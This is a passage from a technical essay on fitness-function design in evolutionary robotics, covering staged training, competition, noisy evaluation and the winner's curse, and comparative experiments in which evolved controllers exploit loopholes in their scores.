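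In the light-switching experiment, evolution never got started with the compact encoding and fixed connections. In 200,000 trials (ten runs of 200 generations with 100 controllers each), no controller spent a single time step under the lit lamp. Floreano and Urzelai blame the encoding, which was probably too restrictive for any controller to do the task. They could not have inferred this from the scores alone, because a population close to a solution and one that can never reach it both score zero.

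It is hard to know how often this happens. *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers* (Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen) quotes Mouret and Doncieux's warning that the published work "hides many unsuccessful attempts" to evolve complex behaviours by rewarding only overall performance.

Partial credit is one way to give failed controllers different scores, though novelty search can work without such differences. Researchers have also changed the scoring as evolution proceeds, started evolution in an easier environment, or made controllers compete with each other.

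### Changing the score in stages

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a robot that moved by sight. It hung from an overhead frame that carried it around an arena, and its camera pointed at a mirror that turned with the robot's heading. The controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the image. The size and position of these patches evolved along with the layout of the network.

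The robot had to approach a triangle on a white wall and avoid a rectangle. According to Nelson and colleagues, evolution went through three scores, each a sum over 20 moments of the trial:

1. The first rewarded distance from the wall opposite the target, so it favoured robots that crossed the arena.
2. The second rewarded closeness to a single target.
3. The third applied when there were two targets. It rewarded approaching the triangle and penalised approaching the rectangle:

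   F₃ = Σ [c₁(D₁ − d₁) − c₂(D₂ − d₂)]

   where D₁ and D₂ are the starting distances from the triangle and the rectangle, d₁ and d₂ are the current distances, and c₁ and c₂ are weights that the researchers found by experiment.

Each stage lasted 20 generations, and the best controller of one stage supplied the starting population for the next. After 60 generations, the robot could pick out the triangle and drive to it. Harvey and colleagues report 1.5 hours per generation, which puts the total at about 90 hours.

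The researchers used prior knowledge to choose the stages. They assumed that a robot should learn first to cross the arena, then to aim at something, and then to tell shapes apart. Nelson and colleagues warn that for harder tasks nobody may be able to work out a suitable series of stages.

Although the goals were staged, none of the three scores specified how to recognise a triangle. Floreano and Urzelai cite this robot as an example of a surprisingly simple solution, because it told the shapes apart by comparing the activity of two well-placed patches, without elaborate image processing.

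Duarte and colleagues took the division of a task much further. Their e-puck had to leave a room with obstacles, enter a maze with two junctions, find a teammate, and guide it back. Two rows of flashing lights near the start of the maze showed the way, so the robot had to remember them until it reached the junctions. The researchers evolved a small network for each basic skill, then evolved further networks that chose which skill to use. The finished controller completed the rescue in more than 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on a real robot.

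Even the first part, leaving the room, was difficult to evolve. A robot that got out scored at least 5 points, plus up to one more for speed, while a robot that stayed inside scored up to 1 point for how close it came to the exit. Only three of the ten runs produced controllers that got out in more than 90% of trials. In the other seven, the robots mostly circled and hit things, and sometimes found the exit by chance.

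A person decided how to divide the rescue task, and some of the scores enforced that division. Duarte and colleagues introduced a type of score that rewards the network that chooses between skills for activating the one that suits the current part of the task, instead of for completing the whole task. This type of score is far from an aggregate score on any of the rankings of prior knowledge, but it does not need to become more complicated as the task grows.

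Staging does not always help. Duarte and colleagues report that Christensen and Dorigo evolved a group of connected robots to move towards a light without falling into holes. Neither learning the sub-tasks in sequence nor making the environment gradually harder gave any benefit over evolving the whole behaviour at once. Moving towards the light and avoiding holes were closely integrated in that task, which may be why learning them separately did not help.

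### Changing the environment in stages

In 2000 Nakamura and others kept an aggregate score and made the environment harder instead. A simulated Khepera with a gripper had to pick up a peg and drop it outside the arena, and its score was the time left when it finished:

F = tmax − tfinish

Evolution began with the end of the task:

1. For 100 generations, the robot started each trial already holding the peg, so it only had to reach the edge and let go.
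2. For 400 generations, it started with the peg directly in front of its gripper.
3. For the last 100 generations, it started at a random position and had to find the peg.

The chances in the earlier peg example show why this helps. A robot that starts with the peg in its gripper has a 1 in 25 chance of carrying it out, so about four of 100 random controllers succeed in the first generation. Once the population does this reliably, a controller that starts in front of a peg only has to grip it, which has a 1 in 20 chance, so about five succeed. The chance of finding the peg is also 1 in 20. Evolution faces three searches with several successes in each generation, instead of one search with a success every 100 generations.

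Nakamura's final controllers could do the whole task in simulation. Nelson and colleagues say that the score adds no prior knowledge, but that choosing the three environments required the designers to know a workable solution. Starting with the peg in the gripper builds in the assumption that carrying a peg to the edge is part of the solution. Robots therefore have no chance in the first stage to learn to push pegs out without lifting them.

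Nolfi had evolved almost the same behaviour three years earlier, with a far more elaborate score. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, he identified the sub-behaviours, evolved most of them, programmed one by hand, and evolved a module to coordinate them. The scoring rules allowed only one overall solution, in which the robot wandered until it detected a peg, picked it up, went to the edge and dropped it. After ten runs of 1,000 generations, the best controllers succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on a real Khepera robot.

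Duarte and colleagues describe Nolfi's work on this kind of task differently. They report that several output units competed for control of each motor, and that the division of the task among them evolved. Nolfi may therefore have divided the task by hand in only some of the versions he tried.

The two peg experiments show that a robot can learn this sequence without a score that specifies its steps. They do not show which approach works better, because Nolfi's controllers worked on a physical robot, Nakamura's were tested only in simulation, and the two used different kinds of network. There is also no evidence that Nakamura's controllers found a different solution from the one Nolfi had specified.

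Gomez and Miikkulainen tested easier environments more directly. In their simulated hunting task, the prey stood still at first, then moved faster as the hunters improved. Duarte and colleagues report that these hunters became more efficient and used more general strategies than hunters that evolved without the stages. But when Nelson and Grant compared staged environments with a single environment in the task described below, they found no clear advantage for either.

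### Letting controllers compete

Nelson and Grant relied on improving opponents instead of planned stages. They evolved teams of robots with colour cameras for a game in a maze. Each team had a marker object, and a team won if it found the other team's marker first. All the robots in a team ran the same network, and every generation played a tournament. The score was

F = 1.5 × wins − 0.5 × draws − 1 × losses

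The designers chose weights that can favor a team that often loses over one that always draws. A controller that draws every game averages −0.5. One that wins a fraction p of its games and loses the rest averages 1.5p − (1 − p), which is better than −0.5 when p is above 0.2. Selection therefore favors a team that wins one game in four and loses the other three over a team that never loses but never finds the marker. The designers probably wanted this, since a team that blocks its opponents without searching has not learned the task.

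Competition did not solve the bootstrap problem by itself, because two teams of random robots in a complex maze will usually both fail to find anything. If no controller in the population could win a game, the computer switched to a fallback score. This score rewarded the greatest distance a robot travelled, and subtracted points if the whole team got stuck or if the robots gave commands their motors could not carry out. The prior knowledge is in this fallback, which assumes that robots that travel further are more likely to find a marker. Once a controller won, the score no longer used this assumption.

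After a population of 40 controllers had evolved for 450 generations, the best teams were competitive on real robots with controllers hand-designed for the game. That is a demanding comparison, although Nelson and colleagues do not say how many games the evolved teams won.

Rising skill is harder to verify when controllers are scored only against each other. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey in separate populations of 100, with the scores

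F(prey) = t / tmax
F(predator) = 1 − t / tmax

where t is the time at which the predator touched the prey. A catch after 30% of the trial gives the prey 0.3 and the predator 0.7. The two scores always add up to 1, so both populations can become much more skilful while their average scores stay at 0.5. They can also both get worse without the scores revealing it.

Both populations were reasonably competent after about 25 generations, but performance then rose and fell in cycles instead of improving steadily. A predator that specialises in catching prey that flee to the left will do well until most prey flee to the right, and by the time predators have adapted, fleeing to the left may work again. Old strategies then keep evolving again. Nolfi and Floreano reduced the cycling somewhat by also using champions from earlier generations as opponents, so that controllers still needed the abilities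 their ancestors had needed.

Competition also requires a suitable opponent. Games and pursuit tasks provide one, but collecting pegs does not unless the designer turns it into a contest. The designer can then also build prior knowledge into the rules of that contest.

### Is aggregate selection necessary?

Nelson and colleagues claim that aggregate selection in some form "appears to be necessary" for evolving complex controllers in general, if designers want to avoid restricting the result with their own ideas. They think staged scores share the main drawback of behavioural ones, which is that they mostly refine people's own strategies. The claim depends largely on its condition, because a score that leaves out the designer's ideas about method is more or less aggregate by definition. Whether such scores can produce complex behaviour is a separate question that needs evidence.

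The most complex behaviours in their survey combine three or four skills. They give four examples that evolved under scores with relatively little prior knowledge: the light-switching robot, Nakamura's peg collector, the maze teams, and Capi and Doya's robot, which had to visit three places in a fixed order. Capi and Doya's robot earned a point for reaching the correct next place, lost a point for reaching a wrong one, and lost 30 points if it only spun on the spot.

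None of the four experiments shows a purely aggregate score producing a complex behaviour on a real robot without help. Nelson and colleagues themselves class the scores for light switching and for the three places as tailored. The peg collector needed staged environments and ran only in simulation, and the maze teams had a fallback score. Nelson, the survey's first author, also worked on the maze experiment, so the claim favours an approach he had used himself.

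The successes with unaided aggregate scores are also weak evidence because, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, most tasks in the field are simple enough for an unmodified aggregate score to work. Random controllers sometimes succeed at them or at least make measurable progress, so the bootstrap problem hardly arises. These experiments do show that many elaborate scores for simple tasks were unnecessary. But they can't show what would happen with tasks where almost every early attempt fails, which are the tasks where the claim matters.

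Nelson and colleagues say that evolution has not yet produced controllers for truly complex tasks, and that doing so may require new ways of evaluating fitness. They suggest using a tailored score until the robots can do the task badly but detectably, then switching to an aggregate score with competition. They answer "probably no" to the question of whether such methods could produce controllers for arbitrarily difficult tasks.

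They also point out that even an aggregate score imposes a task. For a robot meant to adapt to any environment, the purest test would be whether it survives, so failures would have to be real. With 50 robots, 100 generations and half of the robots failing in each generation, evolution would wreck 2,500 robots. For now, the test has to be run in simulation, where a programmer decides what counts as damage.

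The rescue robot is the clearest counterexample to the broader claim that complex behaviour of any kind needs aggregate selection. It learned to avoid obstacles, remember two signals, choose two turns and lead another robot home under scores that followed a human plan, so it did not have to learn the plan itself. A designer who needs a working rescue robot loses little by supplying the plan, but a designer who does not know how the rescue should go has no plan to divide into parts.

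## How poor controllers score well by luck

When success is rare, the first controller to succeed may have done so by accident. A robot that drives in random loops will sometimes cross the right patch of floor. If the fitness function records only success, that robot scores as high as one that searched for the patch, and evolution then copies its controller.

A poor controller can also score well for reasons other than luck, and each cause needs its own check. Its strategy may work only in the conditions it evolved in. The loops in the lamp-switching task, for example, did badly on a larger robot. Or the measure may have a flaw that lets a controller score well every time without doing the task.

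| Why the score is too high | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the trial | Repeat the trial with new random starts | The score falls |
| Fit to the training conditions only | Change the room, the robot or the length of the trial | The score survives repetition but falls here |
| A flaw in the measure | Compare the score with the intended outcome, for example by watching the robot | The score can stay high throughout, but the robot has not done the task |

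The checks overlap a little. A robot that circles in an open room exploits a flaw in Floreano and Mondada's corridor score, but its score would also drop in a narrow corridor. A drop under new conditions therefore doesn't prove that the measure is sound.

### Trial length and the robot that stood still

In *O impacto da duração do episódio de avaliação na robótica evolutiva*, Rosa, Marzarotto and Carvalho evolved simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. They were following up a 2022 study, done with Stefano Nolfi, which found that trial length could drastically change both the speed and the result of evolution. The score rewarded progress, subtracted penalties for movement, and added one point for every time step the robot stayed upright. Afterwards, they retested each robot in 1,000 new trials of 1,000 steps each.

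When a one-legged robot evolved in trials of 1,000 steps, it usually learned to balance instead of hop. Balancing to the end earned 1,000 points, and trying to hop early risked a fall that would lose most of them. In the retest, these robots averaged 1,014 points, with a spread of 4. Their scores were the most repeatable in the experiment, so retesting could not have revealed that they were balancing instead of hopping.

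In trials of 100 steps, balancing earned at most 100 points, but jumping could earn more. The robots learned to jump but fell soon afterwards. The short trials often ended before a fall could lower their scores, so they were rewarded for a strategy that failed in longer trials. When the researchers lengthened the trials gradually from 100 to 1,000 steps, all ten runs produced steady hopping and the average score rose to 2,443. Changing the length at random in every generation, as in the 2022 study, added so much noise that the desired behaviour did not evolve.

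Rosa and colleagues watched five trials of each robot to compare its score with the intended outcome. Two-legged robots evolved in gradually longer trials averaged 1,426 points, although most had only partly learned to walk, while those evolved in 200-step trials averaged 1,086 and mostly walked steadily. With ten robots in each group and spreads of about 600 points, the difference in averages could be due to luck, but the score clearly did not closely reflect how well the robots walked.

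A flawed model can make a poor option score best even when luck plays no part. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which researchers choose the treatment that a statistical model predicts will work best. The data contain no noise, the model is accurate overall, and the researchers check it on separate data. The chosen treatment's predicted result is close to the best possible, but its real result is zero because the model is badly wrong about that treatment.

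### Success or failure in one trial

Suppose a generation has 100 controllers. Two are skilled and succeed in half of their trials, while the other 98 succeed by chance in 5% of theirs. After one trial each, the expected numbers of winners are

98 × 0.05 = 4.9 unskilled
2 × 0.5 = 1 skilled

Only 17% of the winners are skilled. If the designer instead requires three successes in five trials, an unskilled controller passes about 0.12% of the time, while a skilled one still passes half the time. About 90% of the winners are then skilled, but the generation takes 500 trials.

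A cheaper rule gives everyone one trial, gives only the winners four more, and again requires three successes in total.

| Rule | Trials | Unskilled winners | Skilled winners | Share skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed in one trial | 100 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Succeed in three of five | 500 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Retest winners only | About 124 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 91% |

Retesting only the winners saves three-quarters of the trials, but it discards any skilled controller that fails its first trial. This rule selects neither of the two skilled controllers in 43% of generations, compared with 25% for the other two rules.

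Even a single trial per controller helps, because offspring inherit skill but not luck. If copies of the winners fill the next generation and mutation does no harm, about 17 of its 100 controllers are skilled. After one trial each, about 67% of that generation's winners are skilled, and about 95% of the next generation's are. The three generations take 300 trials in total. This works only if every controller gets a new score in each generation.

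### Why the best score is too high

The same problem affects scores that vary continuously. Suppose 100 controllers all have a true average score of 50, and their scores vary randomly between trials with a standard deviation of 10. The expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5, so the best controller will score about 75. In its next trial it will score 50 on average. The error grows with the number of controllers. The best of ten would score about 65 and the best of 1,000 about 82.

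Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. The highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the jar's value. Selection also favours any candidates that the measure overrates more than others, so it can magnify the measure's flaws as well as luck.

Real controllers also differ in ability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns language models that improve themselves by testing changes, gives a formula that also fits this case. The best score is too high by an average of

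(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in ability, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If ability and noise both have a standard deviation of 10, σ is about 14.1 and h² is 0.5. The best of 100 controllers then scores about 35 points above the average, but only half of that lead is real. Selection has still found a good controller, and the mistake would be to believe its score.

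Accepting only apparent improvements makes the error worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a parent's true score is known, and a mutation produces an offspring whose true score is lower by one standard deviation of the noise. The offspring will still appear better than its parent about 16% of the time. In those cases its measured score is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so the designer sees an average gain of about half a standard deviation even though the controller got worse.

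### Keeping a lucky champion

Many evolutionary algorithms copy the best controllers unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. If these controllers also keep their old scores, a poor one can survive for many generations because of a single lucky trial.

If each generation produces another 100 controllers that all deserve 50, the record will rise to about 82 after ten generations and 88 or 89 after a hundred, although no controller has improved. A graph of the best score would look like steady progress. After a hundred generations, a controller that deserves 60 would have only about a 0.2% chance of beating the record in one trial.

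Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe how lucky scores affect MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for many different good controllers. It sorts them into a grid by how they behave and keeps the best one in each cell. A lucky controller can hold its cell until an even luckier one replaces it. Errors in measuring behaviour can also put a controller in the wrong cell. If a sensor error makes a fast four-legged gait look three-legged, that gait can keep every real three-legged gait out of the three-legged cell.

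Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the harm by retesting each controller in the final grid 512 times. On a simulated two-legged walker whose starting position varied, the grid from MAP-Elites was worse than one filled from randomly generated controllers. MAP-Elites keeps testing small variations of controllers that have done well, so similar controllers get many chances to score well by luck.

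### Which scores are noisiest

Luck affects pass-or-fail scores most when success is rare. A controller that succeeds half of the time scores either 0 or 1 in a single trial, and when nearly all the others score 0, one accidental success is enough to win. In competitive scoring, a controller can also score well by meeting a weak opponent. Training-data functions avoid this kind of luck, because a controller that gives the same output for the same input gets the same error on the same recordings every time. However, they can reward a controller for fitting the training conditions too closely.

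A behavioural score adds up many measurements, but good and bad luck need not cancel out, because the steps of a trial are not independent. A walking robot that starts off balance and falls at step 50 cannot score in the next 950 steps.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured how much luck remains in such scores. They evolved five simulated robots that earned points at every step, mainly for progress, with extra terms for some robots, such as staying upright. The joints started at slightly different angles in each trial. To measure the noise:

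1. They tested every controller in the population twice and ranked the population after each test.
2. They calculated how many places a controller moved on average, as a share of the largest possible move. This is 0 if luck plays no part and about 0.333 if the rankings are pure chance.
3. They expressed the result as a signal-to-noise ratio, (0.333 − move) / 0.333.

The ratio was 25% for the one-legged hopper and 3% for the humanoid. In a population of 40 hoppers, a controller therefore moved about 10 places between tests, compared with 13 by chance. Among 500 humanoids, it moved about 161 places, compared with 166 by chance.

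Noisy trials are only one cause of these low ratios. The algorithm made each generation by adding small random changes to one network, so the controllers were probably close in ability and easy to misrank. Evolution still produced effective movement in every robot except the humanoid, and most humanoid runs also succeeded once the researchers made the starting positions more alike.

### Averaging over several trials

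Averaging a controller's score over n independent trials divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so four trials halve it and ten cut it to about a third. At the pace of Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, ten trials per controller would lengthen a 100-generation run from 65 hours to 27 days.

Carvalho and Nolfi compared 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 trials per controller. They did not equalise total simulated time, so runs with ten trials per controller got ten times as much as runs with one. Averaging scores across trials significantly improved the hopper, the humanoid and a four-legged robot. It made no significant difference to the half-cheetah and made the two-legged walker worse. They suggest that averaging may favour mediocre but reliable strategies over those that sometimes do very well and sometimes fail.

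Flageat and Cully saw a similar problem when they held the total number of trials constant. Testing each new controller several times left fewer trials for others, and at the smallest total they used, repeated testing did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. They suspect that averaging the results removed early controllers that could walk only occasionally but might have led to better ones.

Some noise can even help evolution find better controllers. When Carvalho and Nolfi used a score with a large bonus for staying upright, many robots learned to stand still. Strong random disturbances to the motors made this less likely, and robots that evolved with these disturbances did better even in retests with almost none.

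### Retesting the best

Retesting only the controllers that evolution might keep uses fewer trials. Flageat and colleagues reserved 25% of each generation's trials for this in a version of MAP-Elites. With 128 trials, for example, the algorithm tests 96 new controllers and retests 32 old ones. It pools all of a controller's results and keeps up to eight candidates per cell in case the top one scored well by luck.

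This method did at least as well as the best alternative on every task, and better than all of them on the four-legged robot. Adding it to another established algorithm improved the results on all three tasks tested, without increasing the total number of trials. Retesting every stored controller in each generation also worked well where it was possible, but on two tasks it would have taken more trials than the whole budget allowed.

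However, *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that some simple search methods handle noise much better if they never retest a parent. If a good parent is retested, an unlucky result can make it look bad, and a worse offspring can then replace it. In the problem studied, a parent's lucky score does less harm because a solution whose true score is that high is only a few changes away.

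*Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) found that retesting helped when solutions were strings of 50 to 1,000 bits, but not when they had 10.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the algorithm uses the new result. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) defines re-evaluation as calculating a new score whenever the algorithm needs one, so a single bad trial can remove a good parent. Flageat and colleagues combine old and new results, which makes one bad trial matter less. Robot trials also differ from bit strings because a lucky score may be impossible to reach without the luck. If a robot scored well because it started beside the goal, there may be no similar controller that could earn the same score from an ordinary start.

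Retesting also lets a newcomer with one lucky trial displace a controller with a good average over many trials. Flageat and Cully reduced this risk by testing newcomers about as often as the typical stored controller, which improved results slightly but took longer.

A correction that takes less computation is to pull each controller's average score towards the population mean, more strongly when it comes from fewer trials. Suppose the mean is 50 and both ability and noise have a standard deviation of 10. A newcomer that scores 80 in one trial has an estimated true score of 65. A controller that averages 70 over ten trials has an estimate of about 68, so it should keep its place.

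### Sharing the starting conditions

Giving every controller the same starts removes one source of luck without adding trials. Suppose the difficulty of the start contributes a standard deviation of 8 to the scores and other random factors contribute 6, for a combined standard deviation of 10. If all 100 controllers are equally good and face the same start, the best score will be about 15 points above the average, instead of 25 with different starts. This assumes that an easy start helps all of them equally.

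It is hard to start every controller in the same situation when robots evolve while they operate. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of such work, notes that a controller may score too low if it takes over in a bad situation and too high if it takes over in a good one. Some researchers therefore retest controllers that seem good with some probability. Testing similar controllers on several robots at once also reduces the noise in the scores.

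If the starts never change, evolution can adapt to them, as it did to the fixed rooms in Hoffmann and Pfister's experiment. Montes-Gonzalez avoided this in the e-puck experiment by giving all 48 controllers in a generation the same six trials and drawing six new ones for the next generation. The ten best controllers passed unchanged into the next generation, but they were tested on the new trials too.

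The best average over six trials was still probably too high. Montes-Gonzalez therefore compared the best controllers of the last ten generations in 12 new trials and chose the one with the highest average. Because that average was also the best of several, the final scores came from another 100 trials.

Montes-Gonzalez then moved the three champions that had scored almost the same without a compass to a larger arena and ran longer trials. The score fell by 5% for the pair that signalled on the food, 23% for the pair that used a beacon and 36% for the pair that searched in silence. More trials in the original arena would not have shown this difference.

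## Experiments that vary the knowledge and keep the task

Nolfi and Floreano distinguish scores that reward particular behaviour from scores that measure only the outcome. Explaining this distinction, Montes-Gonzalez writes that the first kind guides the search but can impose the designer's solution. To measure each effect, researchers have to evolve controllers for one task under several scores and compare the results. They can't do this by comparing separate papers because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, nobody knows how good one paper's controllers are relative to another's. Only a handful of direct comparisons exist, and their results disagree.

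### Sensor readings, driving style or ground covered

Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, varied both the score and the surroundings in which the controllers evolved. A simulated Khepera had to drive all the way round a labyrinth, a winding passage with no branches. They compared three scores:

- The sensor score multiplied speed, straightness and centring, and subtracted points for collisions. A robot was centred when the infrared readings on its left and right were equal.
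- The behaviour score left out centring but kept the rest.
- The task score was the percentage of the floor that the robot covered.

Under the survey's definitions, the sensor and behaviour scores are both behavioural. The task score is aggregate if the task is to cover ground.

The rectilinear labyrinth had passages of equal width and only right-angled turns. The dead-end labyrinth added a place where the robot had to turn round and thin walls that its sensors could easily miss. The angle labyrinth had bends at many angles and passages of varying width.

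For each of the nine combinations, Wales and colleagues ran four separate evolutions of 300 generations with 30 controllers. A trial lasted 300 simulated seconds, long enough for two laps. They tested the highest-scoring controller from each evolution four times in each labyrinth, for a total of 36 controllers and 432 test drives. A drive counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole path.

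Wales and colleagues had to repair the sensor score repeatedly because evolution found "numerous loopholes", simpler behaviours that scored well but that they didn't want. They don't list the loopholes, but a score for centring alone would reward a robot for parking halfway between two walls. Factors for speed and straightness discourage parking and spinning, as they do in Floreano and Mondada's corridor score. That score also has a factor for distance from walls, which centring does not replace. A robot pressed squarely against the end of a passage with its wheels turning still has balanced sensor readings, so only the collision penalty counts against it. Wales and colleagues describe the final formula as ad hoc and unwieldy.

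Both the sensor score and the behaviour score had at least one loophole, because neither recorded where the robot had been. A robot that drives down a straight passage, turns round at the end and drives back keeps nearly all of its points. This was the most common failure among these controllers. Many controllers from the rectilinear labyrinth turned round at the first or second bend, then drove back and forth along a single straight passage until time ran out.

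Controllers that evolved under the sensor score rarely completed a labyrinth. Those from the rectilinear labyrinth did best and succeeded equally often in all three labyrinths. However, one of the four controllers made all of that group's successful drives, so the equal success rates are evidence of good generalisation in only that controller.

Of the controllers evolved with the behaviour score, only those from the angle labyrinth mostly succeeded, but they did well everywhere, even at the dead end, which they had never met. Wales and colleagues suggest that a robot facing only right angles and dead ends can turn by 90 or 180 degrees without checking its sensors, while one facing bends of many angles has to keep checking them as it turns.

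Controllers evolved with the task score did well in the rectilinear labyrinth but hardly better than the sensor-score controllers in the other two. They mostly got stuck in corners and angles. Turning back adds nothing to the score when the floor behind is already covered, so they evolved a tendency not to turn far, even though escaping a dead end requires a large turn.

### Weaving for squares

The task score also had a loophole. Wales and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the floor into squares half as wide as the robot and counting a square as covered when the robot's position fell inside it. Many robots therefore wove from side to side down the passages, which covered more squares. Others kept close to the walls and moved so slowly that they could not finish in time.

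Suppose a stretch of passage is 20 squares long and wide enough for the robot's centre to pass through either of two columns of squares. A robot that drives straight through collects 20 squares, but one that weaves between the columns can collect up to 40. The weaving robot can therefore get only 60% of the way and still score higher, with 24 squares. Squares as wide as the passage would remove the incentive to weave, but no single size would fit the angle labyrinth, where the width varies.

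Wales and colleagues conclude that the middle level of knowledge works best when the training environment is varied enough. Their results support this for the three scores they used, but are weaker evidence about aggregate scores in general. The final test was whether a robot could complete the path in time, and weaving wastes time. A score for progress along the passage would have specified no more about how to drive than the area score did, and it would not have rewarded weaving.

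The fixed budget also matters. Further trials by Wales and colleagues suggested that the task score produces more robust controllers after longer evolution with a larger population and a more complex labyrinth. The training labyrinth made as much difference as the fitness function, since controllers evolved with the behaviour score did well after training in one labyrinth but poorly after training in the other two.

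### Four ways to score box-pushing

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper, Kortmann and Postma reached a different verdict in 2000. Their Khepera had to push a box towards a light, and they evolved separate populations under four scores. Nelson and colleagues give them as follows:

1. F = D − ½g, for the whole trial
2. f = ΔD − ½Δg, at each step
3. f = c₁(s₂ + s₃) + 1 − c₂P, at each step
4. f = c₁(s₂ + s₃) + c₂|vl + vr| − c₃|vl − vr|, at each step

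D is the distance the box moved, g is the gap between robot and box, and Δ marks a change during one step. P is the combined reading of four light sensors, s₂ and s₃ are the readings of the two front proximity sensors, vl and vr are the wheel speeds, and the c's are weights.

With populations of 30, evolution settled on a solution within 250 generations under all four scores. The first score, which contained the least prior knowledge, produced the best controllers, and the researchers demonstrated only those on the real robot. Nelson and colleagues infer that the researchers' assumptions about what a good solution looks like may not have helped.

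The fourth score shows how such assumptions can go wrong. It rewards a robot for driving fast and straight with something close in front of it. A robot pushing a box gets full marks, but so does a robot driving into a wall.

However, the first score gives partial credit for finishing closer to the box, which makes it tailored rather than purely aggregate by the survey's definitions. Among robots that never touch the box, one that finishes 10 cm away scores −5 and one that finishes 40 cm away scores −20, so selection can favour approaching the box before any robot has pushed it. The experiment therefore supports a simple tailored score over more prescriptive ones, but it did not include a score for success alone.

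The difference between the first two scores is harder to explain as a difference in knowledge. If D is the length of the box's path, adding up the second score over a trial gives

D − ½(g_end − g_start) = F + ½g_start

When all the robots start equally far from the box, the two scores rank them identically. If D in the first score is instead the straight-line distance between the box's first and last positions, the scores differ, because a robot that pushes the box in circles earns points only under the second. The survey's wording allows either reading.

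As printed in the survey, the first, second and fourth scores also leave out the light, so a robot that pushed the box directly away from the light could get a high score under each of them. The survey may have simplified the formulas, or the researchers may have judged the controllers mainly by how far the box moved. If they judged mainly by distance, the first score had an advantage, because it had selected for nearly the same quantity. Nelson and colleagues do not report how the researchers measured quality, and say the result was not truly statistically significant.

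### Three classes on one real robot

*Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles* (Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis, 2009) compared three of the survey's classes directly. Doitsidis also co-wrote the survey. A wheeled robot had 30 seconds to reach a target in an arena of 3.7 by 4.5 metres, and all 80 generations ran on the physical robot. The behavioural score multiplied wheel speed by clearance from obstacles and had no term for the target. The aggregate score measured only how close to the target the robot finished, and the tailored score added clearance to that.

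The researchers then tested the best controllers on four new courses and rated them on closeness to the target, time, clearance and speed. Each measure was worth up to 1 point, with the full point going to the best robot. The average totals were 3.79 for both the tailored and aggregate scores and 3.68 for the behavioural score. Doitsidis and colleagues conclude that the tailored score suits this problem best, but it led the aggregate score by only 0.004 points out of 4.

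The published figures are also not fully consistent. The measurements for the second and third courses are identical, but the ratings differ. On the fourth course, the behavioural controller finished closest to the target in the shortest time, and its measurements give a rating of about 3.98, not the 3.77 in the paper. Correcting this raises its average to 3.74, which still puts it last, but by about half the original margin.

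The similarity of the three results is more informative than their order. The behavioural score gave no credit for approaching the target, yet its controller came within 6 to 11 cm of it on every course. This was possible because a human expert had already written the if–then rules that steered the robot, and one of their inputs was the difference between the robot's heading and the desired heading. Evolution adjusted only what terms such as "close" and "far left" meant. Doitsidis and colleagues also penalised any robot that spent its trial too near obstacles, whichever score it evolved under, so even the aggregate score included some knowledge about clearance. Because all three scores were used with so much of the same knowledge, the choice between them could make little difference to the results.

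### Scoring against a planned route

More knowledge can make a task harder even when the knowledge is correct. In *Investigating an A-star Algorithm-based Fitness Function for Mobile Robot Evolution*, Prabhu, Kyberd and Wetherall evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots, which had 100 seconds to travel from the centre of a 4-metre arena to a goal. Their basic score measured only the robot's straight-line distance from the goal at the end.

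The alternative used A-star, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route across a map:

1. The computer divided the arena into 5 cm squares and excluded those that the robot could not enter because of obstacles or its own size.
2. A-star found the shortest route through the remaining squares.
3. An imaginary robot followed this route at the real candidate's current speed.
4. The candidate lost points for every moment it spent away from the imaginary robot.
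5. It gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and smaller amounts for arriving early, finishing nearby and not standing still.

Prabhu and colleagues ran each score ten times for each of three goals.

| Goal | Reached with basic score | Reached with A-star score |
|---|---|---|
| C, no obstacles | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| A, with obstacles | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| B, behind an obstacle | 5 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

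For goals A and C, every run with the basic score succeeded within 90 generations. With the A-star score, the slowest successful run took 5,000 generations for A and 500 for C, although the resulting robots for C were smaller and faster. For goal B, the five failures under the basic score were typical deception, with robots pressed up against the obstacle between them and the goal. The A-star score should have led robots around the obstacle, but it did worse, and all five successful runs used the basic score. If the two scores were equally good, all five successes would come from the same score only about 3% of the time.

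Prabhu and colleagues blame the score's use of a single ideal route. A robot could lose points for taking a different route that also led to the goal, and it might fail both to follow the ideal route and to reach the goal. Because the ideal route depended on the robot's size, the same controller in a slightly different body might face a completely different one. The researchers had first suspected that the score gave too little incentive to get past the obstacle, but a step-by-step check did not support this.

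The weights may also have contributed. The goal was 1.4 metres from the start, and by the printed formula, a robot that finished exactly at the goal scored only 1.75 points more in the distance term than one that finished at the start. Never standing still earned up to 10 points. A robot that kept moving and ended where it began could therefore score 18.25 points from these two terms, before any points for following the route. The best score in any run for goal B was 18.8.

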